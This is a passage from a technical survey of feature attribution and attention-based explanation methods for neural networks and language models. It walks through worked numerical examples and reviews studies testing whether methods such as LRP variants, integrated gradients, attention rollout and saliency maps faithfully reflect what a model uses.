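Guided backpropagation, from 2014, changes less. An ordinary backward pass stops at a ReLU that received a negative number. Guided backpropagation also sets to 0 any negative rate that arrives at a ReLU from above. Suppose the small network computed $h_1 - 2h_2$ instead. At (3, 1), its gradient is −1 for $x_1$ and 3 for $x_2$. The rate arriving at $h_2$ is −2, so guided backpropagation discards it and returns 1 for both inputs. Someone reading these numbers would expect a larger $x_1$ to raise the output, but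 it lowers it.

The crisp outlines the method produces on photographs are also poor evidence about the model, because they hardly change when researchers replace the upper layers' weights with random numbers.

### Why transformers needed new rules

The basic LRP rule assumes that each layer takes a weighted sum with fixed weights. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, also multiply activations by each other and divide them by numbers computed from the input. Gradient times input can give badly wrong results at these steps.

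When a layer multiplies two activations, gradient times input counts the same relevance twice. If the activations are 2 and 3, their product is 6, but gradient times input assigns 6 to each, for a total of 12. The half-rule halves each share to 3.

Normalisation has the opposite problem. A common version divides activations by their root mean square. For activations of 1 and 7, the divisor is 5, so the outputs are 0.2 and 1.4. Doubling both activations would leave the outputs unchanged, so the gradient-times-input scores for each output always add up to 0. For the output of 1.4, the scores are −0.028 for the activation of 1 and 0.028 for the activation of 7. LRP variants for transformers treat the divisor as a constant, which assigns the full 1.4 to the activation of 7.

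Attention combines several of these difficulties. The model multiplies a list of numbers called a query by a list called a key to score each position, and a softmax turns the scores into attention weights that add up to 1. It then multiplies each weight by a third list, the value, which holds the information to pass on. RelP (Rezaei Jafari and colleagues) and AttnLRP (Achtibat and colleagues, 2024) differ mainly in how they handle attention.

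| Step in the transformer | RelP | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| Normalisation | Treat the divisor as constant | Same |
| Product of two activations in a gate | Half to each | Same |
| Attention weight times value | All to the value | Half to each |
| Softmax | Receives no relevance | Ordinary gradient |
| Query times key | Receives no relevance | Half to each |

RelP simplifies attention by treating the attention weights as constants, but its scores then leave out why the model attended where it did. If "yoga" in the query makes a ranker attend to "chair" on the page, "chair" gets credit for the information it passed on, but "yoga" gets none for directing attention to it.

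AttnLRP also follows this route, so it has to pass relevance back through the softmax. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (Jantsch, Koh and colleagues, 2026) explains why proportional sharing is difficult there. Two scores of 0 produce weights of 0.5 each, and that output can't be divided in proportion to inputs that are both 0. The paper adopts AttnLRP's approximation because it is stable, even though it doesn't conserve relevance.

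Most of these rules take a line or two of code. The programmer tells the software to treat certain quantities as constants, then computes gradient times input as usual, in one backward pass. But this means changing how the backward pass runs inside the model. An auditor who could only request plain gradients from a developer's server couldn't compute AttnLRP scores unless the developer added the rules.

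### Testing the rules on a model's components

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues tested RelP on components inside language models rather than on input words. They judged its results against activation patching, which replaces one component's activation at a time with its activation from a second prompt, then reruns the model to see how the output changes. Attribution patching estimates this change faster by multiplying the gradient by the difference between the two activations. Arora and colleagues point out that this is gradient times input, "rediscovered and renamed" by researchers who study model internals. RelP uses the attribution patching formula with LRP's coefficients in place of the gradient.

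The test used 100 pairs of prompts such as "After John and Mary went to the park, John gave a ball to", which should continue with "Mary". The second prompt in each pair swapped the names' roles. The researchers checked how closely each estimate tracked activation patching. For the MLP blocks of GPT-2 Large, which are the layers that process each position separately between the attention layers, the correlation was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. RelP also did better across the other seven models. Gradient times input can therefore be unreliable in deep transformers, since its scores for those MLP blocks were essentially unrelated to what the blocks did.

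### Sixty language-model failures

The most direct evidence on input tokens comes from *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (Tan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). They used AttnLRP to investigate why small language models failed on benchmarks of instruction following, coding, mathematics and long agent tasks. For each failure, they explained the difference between the logit of the first wrong token in the answer and the logit of an alternative that would have put the answer back on course.

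Four language models each proposed the first wrong token, and people checked the cases where at least two agreed. The researchers kept a failure only if substituting the alternative token corrected the answer and the gap was greater than 1. This left only 17% of the failures on agent tasks and 41% of those in mathematics. The study therefore covers mistakes that changing a single token can fix, which are probably easier to explain than most.

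Tan and colleagues compared methods on 60 randomly chosen failures, masking input tokens from the highest score down until the model stopped choosing the wrong token. This took an average of 1.7 tokens with AttnLRP, 2.0 with CP-LRP (an earlier variant that treats attention weights as constants), and 3.7 with the plain gradient. Both LRP variants led to a fix for every failure, while the gradient did so for 96.7% of them.

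The comparison didn't include gradient times input or integrated gradients, so it is unclear how much of this advantage comes from LRP's rules. The plain gradient is a weak baseline. Jantsch and colleagues tested input attributions on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by blanking out the top-ranked tokens, or all the others, and measuring the probability of the correct answer. On questions about a paragraph of text, random rankings scored 1.75 on their combined measure, the plain gradient −3.27, gradient times input 29.15 and integrated gradients 61.61. They didn't test LRP, so neither study shows whether AttnLRP beats integrated gradients on input tokens.

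Tan and colleagues also asked a model for a Shakespearean itinerary for Japan without any commas, and it wrote a comma after "In the land of thy golden halls". The plain gradient highlighted "Japan" and "Shakespearean", while AttnLRP highlighted "not allowed" and "commas". They take this as a sign that AttnLRP is more faithful, but it could equally be a sign that AttnLRP is more plausible. The model did not follow the instruction, so a faithful map might well highlight the request for Shakespearean style instead.

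The maps were also difficult to interpret. Of 57 failures in instruction following, coding and mathematics, 23 had no clear cause in the input scores. Two annotators judged whether the scores explained each failure, and initially agreed on 71% of the instruction-following cases and 47% of the coding cases. After they discussed their definitions, agreement on coding rose to 88%.

### Learning the scores instead

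Matryoshka attribution, proposed by Arora and colleagues, learns its scores through training instead of using hand-written rules. It ranks a model's components by how necessary they are for preserving the model's behaviour on a set of paired inputs. Every component starts with a score of 0. Each training step draws a pair of inputs and a random budget, the number of components to keep, and converts the scores into shares between 0 and 1 that add up to the budget. With a budget of 2, for example, four components with scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2 get shares of 0.88, 0.73, 0.27 and 0.12.

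The program then runs the model with each component set to a mixture of its own value and its value on the second input. A share of 0.88 means 88% of the former and 12% of the latter. If the output moves away from the original behaviour, a backward pass shows which scores to raise or lower. Because the budget keeps changing, the same scores have to produce both a good top 10 and a good top 100, and the smaller set is always part of the larger one.

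Arora and colleagues prove that the method's first update to the scores is gradient times input with the average subtracted. They also prove that one step of plain gradient descent, averaged over budgets, gives a weighted form of integrated gradients. The method differs from both because it continues training.

They compared the methods on 12 combinations of task and model. For the first measure, they kept the top-ranked components, replaced the rest with their values from the second input, and recorded how much of the logit gap between two tokens remained at various subset sizes. A random ranking scores about 0.25. The second measure is how often the model still gives the original token the higher logit, with more weight on small subsets.

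| Method | Logit gap kept | Preference kept |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input | 0.46 | 0.15 |
| AttnLRP with a conserving softmax rule | 0.56 | 0.14 |
| RelP | 0.72 | 0.26 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 points | 1.30 | 0.47 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 | 0.43 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 | 0.48 |

Conservation, the property LRP was designed around, doesn't seem to improve accuracy here. When Arora and colleagues changed AttnLRP's attention rules so that the softmax conserves relevance, its score on the first measure fell from 1.32 to 0.56, though their particular softmax rule may have caused the drop.

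RelP's result is also weaker than its correlation of 0.956 would suggest. On the task with two names, it scored 0.25 for the smallest GPT-2 model, no better than a random ranking. The two tests differ because activation patching swaps one component at a time, while this benchmark swaps many together. If two components do the same job, swapping either one can have little effect even though swapping both has a large one.

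Matryoshka attribution clearly leads on the first measure, but it was trained on the same logit gap this measure records. A subset can also score above 1 if its logit gap in favor of the original token is larger than the whole model's. On the second measure, Matryoshka attribution leads integrated gradients by only 0.01.

The method also loses some of what feature attribution offers. Its scores give an order but not amounts that add up to the output, since adding 5 to every score would leave the shares unchanged. And the scores describe a whole set of paired inputs, so in a search engine's ranker they could show which parts of the network matter for a certain kind of query, but not which words gave the yoga page its 9.37.

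## Attention weights as evidence of what the model used

Unlike the attribution methods described so far, attention weights don't require a backward pass or repeated runs of the model. A transformer computes them whenever it processes an input, so a program with access to the activations only has to save them.

### How an attention layer works

To update one position in the text, an attention layer compares that position's query list with the key list of every position. (This query isn't the one a user types into a search engine.) It multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and divides by the square root of the lists' length $d$, which keeps long lists from producing huge scores. After the softmax, the output is the weighted sum of the value lists:

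$$s_j = \frac{q \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad \alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_m e^{s_m}}, \qquad o = \sum_j \alpha_j v_j$$

Suppose the model divides its attention between only two words of the yoga page, "chair" and "10". With lists of four numbers, the divisor is 2. If the products add up to 4.4 for "chair" and 0 for "10", the scores are 2.2 and 0. Since $e^{2.2}$ is about 9 and $e^0$ is 1, "chair" gets a weight of about 0.9 and "10" gets about 0.1.

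BERT-Large, a Google language model that many rankers build on, has 24 layers, each of which runs 16 attention computations, called heads, side by side. For an input of 300 tokens, the 384 heads produce about 35 million attention weights, which someone has to reduce to 300 scores, one per token. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) takes the weights from the marker at the start of the input to each of the other tokens in the second-to-last layer, averages them over the heads, and adds up the scores for the pieces of any word that BERT has split. A different layer, or a different way of combining the heads, would give different scores.

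### Why the weights look like an explanation

Attention weights are never negative and add up to 1, with one for each position, so they can be plotted directly as a heatmap. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) calls them a direct indication of which parts of the data are most important to the model, although it also describes the dispute over that interpretation.

A token's contribution to the output is its attention weight multiplied by its value, so a large weight doesn't guarantee a large contribution. To simplify, suppose each value is a single number, with "chair" having a weight of 0.9 and a value of 0.1, and "10" having a weight of 0.1 and a value of 5. "Chair" then contributes 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and "10" contributes 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, which is 85% of the output. A reader looking at a heatmap of the weights would conclude that the layer had mostly used "chair".

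Another problem is that, by the upper layers, a position no longer represents only its own word. The numbers at the "chair" position also contain information that earlier layers copied from the rest of the page, so attention to that position may be attention to information that came from the "10".

### Repairing the weights

Kobayashi and colleagues proposed in 2020 to multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it scales. In the example, this gives the 0.09 and 0.5 that the two words contributed. When they applied the method to BERT, they found that the markers the model adds to its input had large weights but short vectors, so the markers contributed much less than their weights suggested. The method does not account for the vectors' direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other out, and a long vector can have no effect on later layers.

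Multiplying each attention weight by a gradient takes the later layers into account. In 2021, Chefer and colleagues multiplied each weight by the gradient of a chosen output with respect to that weight, discarded negative products and averaged the rest over the heads. This is gradient times input, with the attention weights as the input. *On Commonsense Cues in BERT for Solving Commonsense Tasks* (2020) applies integrated gradients to the attention weights, starting from a baseline in which a head's weights are all zero.

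Each of these gradients measures the effect of changing one weight alone, but the softmax forces the weights to add up to 1. In the example, the gradient for the weight on "chair" is 0.1, which suggests that more attention to "chair" would raise the output. But if "chair" gains 0.01 of attention, "10" loses 0.01, and the output falls by 0.049.

Attention rollout, published by Abnar and Zuidema in 2020, accounts for how information mixes across layers. A transformer layer adds its output to the numbers already at each position, so part of the earlier information remains there. Rollout allows for this by halving all the attention weights and adding 0.5 to each position's weight on itself. It then multiplies the weights along each route through the layers and adds up the products.

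Suppose the ranker reads its score from the opening marker after two layers. In the second layer, the marker gives 0.6 of its attention to "chair" and 0.4 to "10". In the first layer, the "chair" position had given 0.8 of its attention to "10" and kept 0.2 for itself, while the other two positions attended only to themselves. After the adjustment, the weights are:

| Position being updated | On the marker | On "chair" | On "10" |
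|---|---|---|---|
| Marker, first layer | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "Chair", first layer | 0 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| "10", first layer | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Marker, second layer | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

"Chair" reaches the marker by one route, with a weight of 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. "10" reaches it by two routes, one through the "chair" position and one direct, with a total weight of 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.32. The rollout therefore ranks "10" first, whereas the second layer's weights alone rank "chair" first.

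Rollout leaves out the values, so the problem with 0.1 and 5 remains. It also gives the same map for every output, so if a classifier scores a photograph for both "cat" and "dog", rollout can't separate the evidence for the two. Chefer and colleagues' method can, because it starts from the gradient of one chosen score. It then combines the layers much as rollout does.

### The case against attention

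Most of the dispute about attention concerns older and simpler models, in which one attention layer sits between an encoder and the final classifier. The encoder turns each word into a list of numbers called a hidden state, and attention averages the hidden states. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested such models on sentiment, news topics, medical records, question answering and pairs of sentences. Their argument has four premises:

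1. If attention weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of importance.
2. The weights in common models mostly don't agree with them.
3. If attention weights explain a prediction, very different weights should produce a different prediction.
4. Very different weights often produce the same one.

To measure agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention, by gradient, and by how much the output changed when they deleted the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. With an encoder that reads the text in both directions (a BiLSTM), the average agreement between attention and gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class. With a much simpler encoder that processes each word separately, it ranged from 0.48 to 0.84. On film reviews, it was about 0.37 with the BiLSTM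 and 0.65 with the simpler encoder.

Long texts contain many irrelevant words, and their arbitrary ranking could lower tau. Jain and Wallace acknowledge this, but point out that the same noise should have lowered the agreement between gradients and deletion, which was generally much higher. It should also have lowered tau for the simple encoder.

To test alternative weights, they first shuffled each text's attention weights 100 times. They then searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, or 0.05 for question answering. In one negative film review, the model's attention was on "waste". Shuffling the weights typically moved the prediction by only 0.006, and the search found weights that put the attention on "was" instead and left the prediction at 0.01. Someone shown a heatmap of the weights from the search would conclude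 that the model had based its prediction on the word "was".

One exception was the classifier that detected diabetes from hospital discharge notes. When it predicted diabetes, changing the attention usually changed the prediction. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis, and the model can't make the same prediction by attending to other words.

### Why shuffling changes so little

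Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, trace much of this to the similarity of the encoder's hidden states. Attention computes a weighted average of these states, so when they are nearly equal, changing the weights hardly changes the result. If two hidden states are 1.0 and 1.1, weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.01, and swapping the weights gives 1.09. With the values 0.1 and 5 from earlier, the same swap would change the output from 0.59 to 4.51.

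They measured how closely the hidden states of an LSTM, the one-directional version of a BiLSTM, align with their average direction, where 1 means perfect alignment. The scores ranged from 0.43 to 0.77, compared with 0.02 for random directions on the medical data. An LSTM's hidden state summarises everything the network has read so far, so the states of neighbouring words are bound to be similar.

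The weights weren't plausible either. On Amazon reviews, punctuation made up 10.5% of the tokens and received 34% of the attention.

Mohankumar and colleagues then trained LSTMs with a penalty for similar hidden states. On film reviews, the similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, and accuracy dropped by about one percentage point. In these models, shuffling the attention weights did change predictions, and the weights agreed better with gradients. I think this is the most useful result of the dispute, because it makes whether attention weights are good evidence a question about a particular model. An auditor with access to the hidden states can measure their similarity before looking at any heatmap.

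### Removing the attended items

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested whether attention weights show which hidden states matter to the layers above. This is an easier test for attention to pass because it leaves aside how those states relate to the original words. They set chosen weights to zero, scaled up the rest to sum to 1, and checked whether the classifier's decision changed. Their models sorted questions by topic and predicted review ratings.

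Removing the item with the highest weight usually had more effect than removing a random one. On one dataset, removing the highest-weight item changed the decision for 8.7% of texts where removing the random item did not, and the reverse happened for 1.3%. But in 84% to 90% of texts, neither removal changed the decision, partly because a question about sport, for example, may mention it in several sentences, any of which is enough for the decision.

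They then removed items in ranked order until the decision changed, reasoning that a good ranking should need few removals. Ranking by attention usually beat a random order, and ranking by the gradient with respect to each attention weight did better still. In every model with an encoder, texts where the gradient order was faster than the attention order outnumbered those where it was slower by at least 1.6 to 1. Multiplying the gradient by the weight often helped a little more, which supports the kind of repair Chefer and colleagues later made.

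The number of removals needed to change a decision also depended on the encoder. It was highest when a recurrent encoder had spread information across the whole text, and lower when the encoder covered only two neighbours on each side. With no encoder, attention was generally at least as good as the gradient.

### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accept the experiments on agreement but object to the alternative weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the attention weights from the parameters that compute them and searched for new ones separately for each text. For a film review of 179 words, the search can adjust 179 numbers and has to preserve only one prediction, so its success is hardly surprising and doesn't show that any trained model would produce those weights.

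They also reject the requirement that only one set of weights fit a prediction. They argue that attention provides *an* explanation, which isn't false just because another exists. Jain and Wallace had partly anticipated this objection. They accept that a prediction may have several plausible explanations, but hold that in that case the model should highlight all of them.

In the first of several experiments in their reply, Wiegreffe and Pinter fixed all the attention weights to be equal and retrained the models. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy, fell only from 0.964 to 0.960 on news topics, but from 0.775 to 0.706 on diabetes. They argue that when attention adds as little as it does on news topics, finding other weights that work is not evidence against attention as an explanation.

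Next, they trained a whole model to imitate the original's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. This is harder than searching text by text, because one set of parameters has to work for every text. They found such models, but for the same change in predictions, attention differed less than in the text-by-text search. On the scale both papers use, two sets of weights can differ by at most about 0.69. On film reviews, one trained model reached a difference of 0.405, and its predictions moved by 0.014 on average. Another model in their full results reached 0.691, with an average movement of 0.038 and an F1 score of 0.888 instead of 0.902. So even when a single model had to work for every text, attention on film reviews could be almost entirely different with only small changes in predictions and F1 score.

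Finally, they tested whether the alternative weights are useful. They trained a simple classifier that processes each word separately from its neighbours, and had it combine the words using weights supplied from outside.

| Weights supplied | Diabetes | Anaemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal for all words | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
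| From the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| From the trained imitator | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original model's weights helped on every dataset, and the imitator's weights were worse than equal weights on both sets of film reviews. The original weights are therefore not arbitrary. But weights do well on this test if they favor words that are informative on their own. A model could attend to those words and still base its decision on other information in their hidden states, so the result is weaker evidence that the weights are faithful.

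### What survived

Both sides accept that attention agrees only weakly with gradients and deletion in models with recurrent encoders, but it is less clear what this implies. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) reports an objection by Neely and colleagues, who found little agreement among a range of attribution methods. Low agreement counts against attention only if the method it is compared with is close to correct, and Jain and Wallace themselves say that gradients aren't the ground truth.

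A weaker form of the claim that very different weights can give the same prediction also held up. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that it should make anyone looking for one true, faithful explanation in the attention weights cautious. But searching for such weights one text at a time can't support the general conclusion in Jain and Wallace's title.

These experiments do not settle the matter for other tasks. Chaszczewicz cites Vashishth and colleagues, who argue that the three 2019 papers rest on one type of language task and that attention explains more in others. "A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning" still describes the weights as useful for finding faults when someone knows which parts of the input the model should attend to and can see that it attends to others.

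### Markers and stopwords in rankers

Rankers built on BERT take the query and the document as a single input, with one marker at the start and others to separate the texts. In *Understanding the Behaviors of BERT in Ranking*, Qiao, Xiong and colleagues (2019) examined the attention of such a ranker on 100 queries from Bing's search log. The markers received the most attention, and stopwords such as "the" and "of" received as much as other words.

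When they then removed the markers, the ranker's score for placing relevant passages near the top fell by 15%, but removing the stopwords didn't change it. They suggest that BERT learned that stopwords aren't useful and leaves surplus attention on them, since the softmax weights must add up to 1 even when nothing is worth attending to.

Removing the markers is a less decisive test than it seems, because the ranker had never seen an input without them and used them to tell the query from the passage. The drop may reflect an unfamiliar input. The stopword result also doesn't hold for every ranker. *Pretrained Transformers for Text Ranking* (2020) describes another BERT ranker that did worse when researchers removed stopwords and punctuation from queries written as full sentences. BERT learned from ordinary prose, and queries without stopwords no longer resemble it.

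Qiao and colleagues also removed ordinary words one at a time. Most removals barely changed the relevance score, but a few lowered it from nearly 1 to nearly 0. For the query "What is a macchiato coffee drink", the decisive words were "macchiato" and "coffee". The score depended on a handful of words, even though attention in the deeper layers was spread over the whole passage.

Zhan and colleagues compared attention with integrated gradients on a BERT ranker, using a baseline that replaced the query and document with padding. Anand and colleagues report that the two were negatively correlated. This is a worse result than Jain and Wallace's weak positive correlations, since reversing the order of the attention weights would have matched integrated gradients better. Markers and full stops received much of the attention. Zhan and colleagues suspect this is because they occur in nearly every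 document and so carry little information about relevance.

More recent work is more favorable to attention, but it examines the weights only as a second step. Vast, Van Cooten and colleagues (2026), in *How BERT-based Cross-Encoders Model Relevance in Information Retrieval?*, first used a form of integrated gradients to find which heads mattered in three rankers, then looked at what those heads attended to. Some of the most important heads match the query with the document. In the early and middle layers, they link occurrences of the same word, such as "yoga" in the query and "yoga" on the page. In the last layers, they link words with similar meanings in context.

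Vast and colleagues also found that attention to the separating markers works as a "no-op", a way for a head to do nothing, and that the opening marker may serve the same purpose until the later layers. Relevance information gathers in the query's tokens and reaches the opening marker only in the last few layers, so a heatmap taken from that marker in an early layer would show very little about the final score.

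### Moving attention in language models

Models that generate text also tend to direct attention to tokens that carry little information, in their case the first few. Dangal and Shakya (2026) observed this in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* while measuring how attention falls with distance. In LLaMA-3.2-1B, the token 100 places back got 3.7 times as much attention as the token 5 places back. Dangal and Shakya attributed this to their sampling, which at that distance landed on the first token of the text, and left the figure out of their analysis.

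In their main experiment, they changed the attention and observed the behaviour of GPT-2, OPT-1.3B and two sizes of LLaMA-3.2, all small models by current standards. They added a bonus to the attention score of every article, preposition and punctuation mark before the softmax. The largest bonus raised the attention on these tokens by 16% in OPT and 24% in LLaMA-1B. If these tokens help a model keep track of context by receiving attention, more attention should have helped.

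The models mostly didn't improve when the researchers tried to raise attention. GPT-2 and LLaMA-1B showed no reliable change. OPT improved slightly over short distances and got slightly worse over long ones, so its net change was about zero. LLaMA-3B got worse, but the researchers ran it with only two random seeds. They also confirmed the rise in attention only at a distance of 5 tokens, so attention may have changed little at longer distances.

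Inserting a new comma at a clause boundary did help, in that it lowered the probability of the target word less than inserting a random word elsewhere. In GPT-2, at a distance of 80 tokens, the drop was 0.007 for the comma and 0.029 for the random word. Dangal and Shakya think the comma helps because the model computes a new hidden state for it, whereas the bonus only sends more attention to existing states. The different positions of the comma and the random word could also explain part of the gap.

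Their further argument is less convincing. They tested whether the models could recall a fact among distractors, and claim that the results are the opposite of what the loss of attention would predict. At 80 tokens, OPT succeeded in 84% of trials and LLaMA-1B in 58.5%. But OPT also lost less attention over that distance (82%, compared with 90% for LLaMA-1B), so this comparison fits the prediction. Both models did better as the distance grew and attention fell, which does count against the prediction, although the spacing between the facts also changed.

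*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) measures attention without changing it. It compares cases where a model obeyed an instruction not to use a certain word with cases where it didn't. When the pull towards the word was strong, the forbidden word in the instruction received 0.011 of the attention in failures and 0.012 in successes, and the words "Do not" received 0.006 in both. Nobody could have told from these figures whether the model was about to obey. However, they are averages over all the heads, so they could hide a few heads that did track the instruction.

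### Learning which heads to use

Averaging attention weights across heads counts every head equally, including those that do nothing. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025) instead learn a coefficient for each head. They remove parts of a language model's context, record how the probability of its answer changes, and fit the coefficients so that the weighted attention predicts those changes. The fitted coefficients then work on new inputs without further removals.

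Suppose one head puts 0.9 of its attention on "chair" and 0.1 on "10", while a second puts 0.2 on "chair" and 0.8 on "10". A plain average gives 0.55 for "chair" and 0.45 for "10", so "chair" ranks first. If the removals show that the second head is a much better guide, the coefficients might be 0.1 for the first head and 0.9 for the second. The scores are then 0.27 for "chair" and 0.73 for "10".

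Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that this method performs about as well as methods that repeat many removals for each answer, with much less computation. The attention weights alone would not have been enough, because the coefficients come from tests of what happens when text is removed. Any problems with those tests, such as inputs that no longer read like normal text, also affect the method. The coefficients may also fail on inputs unlike those used to fit them. To fit the coefficients, an auditor would need both the attention weights and the output probabilities, but not the parameters or the gradients.

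## Whether the scores reflect the model

Scores computed from the gradient can be a poor guide to what the model relied on, even though they come from the model's internals. Randl and colleagues trust explanations of this kind because they are directly tied to the function they explain. Researchers have no correct explanation to compare the scores with, so they test them indirectly. They damage the model to see whether the explanation changes, or remove the features the explanation ranks highest to see whether the prediction changes.

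### Scrambling the weights

A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so replacing them with random numbers should change any explanation of what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They computed a saliency map for an image, randomised the top layer's weights and computed the map again, then worked down through the network until every weight was random. At each step, they compared the new map with the original by eye and by the rank correlation of their pixel scores. They used a large photograph classifier, Inception v3, and smaller networks for handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

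The maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM changed when the network's weights were randomized. The maps from guided backpropagation stayed the same however much of the network was random. So did those from Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the Grad-CAM map by the guided backpropagation map to get finer detail. A developer who used either of these last two methods to look for a fault in the weights would have seen much the same map with or without the fault.

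Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several blocks of layers had been made random, their maps of a photographed bird still showed its outline, and the ranking of pixels by the size of their scores stayed similar. But when the scores' signs were included, the correlation with the original map fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers changed. Someone looking at a map that shows only the size of each score could easily miss this.

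The outline remains because both methods multiply by the input. Suppose four pixels have values of 0, 0, 5 and 8, and the trained network's gradients for them are 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Gradient times input gives 0, 0, 1 and 0.8. If random weights change the gradients to −0.1, 0.5, −0.3 and 0.2, the scores become 0, 0, −1.5 and 1.6. The maps from the trained and random weights both highlight the last two pixels, because only those pixels aren't black.

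The structure of a vision network can also produce convincing maps without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues analysed a network with a single convolutional layer, which applies the same small filter all over the image. The gradient for a pixel depends on which nearby ReLUs are active. The pattern of active ReLUs is the same across a uniform patch of sky but changes at the edge of a wing, so the map traces edges even when the filter is random. The methods that failed the test also produced the maps that most resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no model.

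In a second test, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The maps from the plain gradient and SmoothGrad differed substantially from those of a normally trained network. Guided backpropagation still assigned positive relevance to most of the digit, although the label was now unrelated to the digit's shape.

Passing these tests is weak evidence of faithfulness. A program that scrambled the weights into a meaningless pattern of pixels would pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did.

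Failing them may also be weaker evidence than it first appeared. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images. If a picture contains only one object, maps of a trained network and a random one may both highlight it. The paper therefore used pictures with more than one object, such as a digit and a geometric shape, and trained one network to name the digit and another to name the shape. On these tasks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the object that determined the label and gave visibly different maps for a random network. The paper concludes that this kind of test gives no reason to prefer one method to the other. Its tasks are artificial, though, and an auditor examining ordinary photographs still has good reason to worry about a map that stays the same when the weights are random.

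### Deleting what the map highlights

Deletion tests check an explanation against the model's behaviour. To test comprehensiveness on the yoga page, a tester would delete the words with the highest scores in the explanation and run the ranker again. If the explanation is faithful, the relevance score should fall further than it would after deleting random words. A test of sufficiency keeps only the highest-scoring words and checks whether the relevance score stays about the same.

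Both tests are weak because a page reduced to "10 chair" is unlike anything in the ranker's training data. Its score might fall because the ranker relied on the missing words, or because the remaining text is so unusual. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) shows how much this can inflate results. It examines explanations that pick out steps in the reasoning a language model writes before its answer. For Llama-70B on a set of commonsense questions, the explanation scored 0.95 for comprehensiveness on the usual scale. But it beat random selections of the same size only 19% of the time, so removing almost any steps would have lowered the model's score about as much.

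*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), by Hooker and colleagues, deals with unfamiliar inputs by retraining the model. Their procedure, ROAR (remove and retrain), removes the top-ranked share of each input's pixels, trains a new network on the altered data and measures its accuracy. The new network was trained on inputs with gaps, so a drop in accuracy suggests that the removed pixels carried useful information. Retraining takes most of the computation. Hooker and colleagues trained five networks for every combination of method and share removed, so comparing four methods at five removal levels would take 100 training runs.

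However, ROAR measures what information was in the data, which may not be what the original model used. Suppose the yoga page's ranker relied on numbers in titles, and an explanation correctly put "10" first. If someone removed the numbers from every title and retrained, the new ranker could learn to use "yoga" and "chair" instead and be just as accurate, in which case the correct explanation would score poorly. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge a related problem with redundant features, where accuracy may not fall until all of them are gone.

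Another problem is that ROAR and a related test, ROAD, give blurry maps higher scores, according to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023). Blurring a map can't add information about the model, so a higher score for the blurred version isn't evidence of a better explanation.

F-Fidelity, a 2025 method, fine-tunes the original model on inputs with parts removed instead of training a new model. Basu and Chakraborty object that this still tests a changed model, whereas an auditor needs to know about the deployed one.

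A developer can avoid the problem by training the model on incomplete text from the start. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, which Guide Labs, a company that builds interpretable models, trained this way. The model learned to fill in randomly masked words, so a masked word is a normal input for it. Guide Labs reports that the model's average benchmark performance is within about 10% of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This approach doesn't help with models already trained in the usual way.

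### The same probabilities, different gradients

Even a perfectly computed gradient can contain information that has no bearing on the prediction. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, consider a classifier with logits $f_i(x)$ and add the same function $g(x)$ to every one of them:

$$\tilde p_i = \frac{e^{f_i(x) + g(x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(x) + g(x)}} = \frac{e^{g(x)}\, e^{f_i(x)}}{e^{g(x)} \sum_j e^{f_j(x)}} = p_i$$
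$$\nabla \big(f_i(x) + g(x)\big) = \nabla f_i(x) + \nabla g(x)$$

Every probability stays the same (first line), but every logit's gradient changes by $\nabla g(x)$, which could be any vector (second line).

Suppose a classifier's logits are $2x_1$ for "cat" and $x_2$ for "dog", so the gradient for "cat" is (2, 0). Adding $10x_2$ to both logits changes this gradient to (2, 10). The second feature now looks five times as important as the first, although the classifier gives the same probabilities for every input. Integrated gradients has the same problem when applied to a logit, because the scores for $10x_2$ are added to the original ones. Its implementation invariance doesn't help, since the two classifiers have the same probabilities but different logits.

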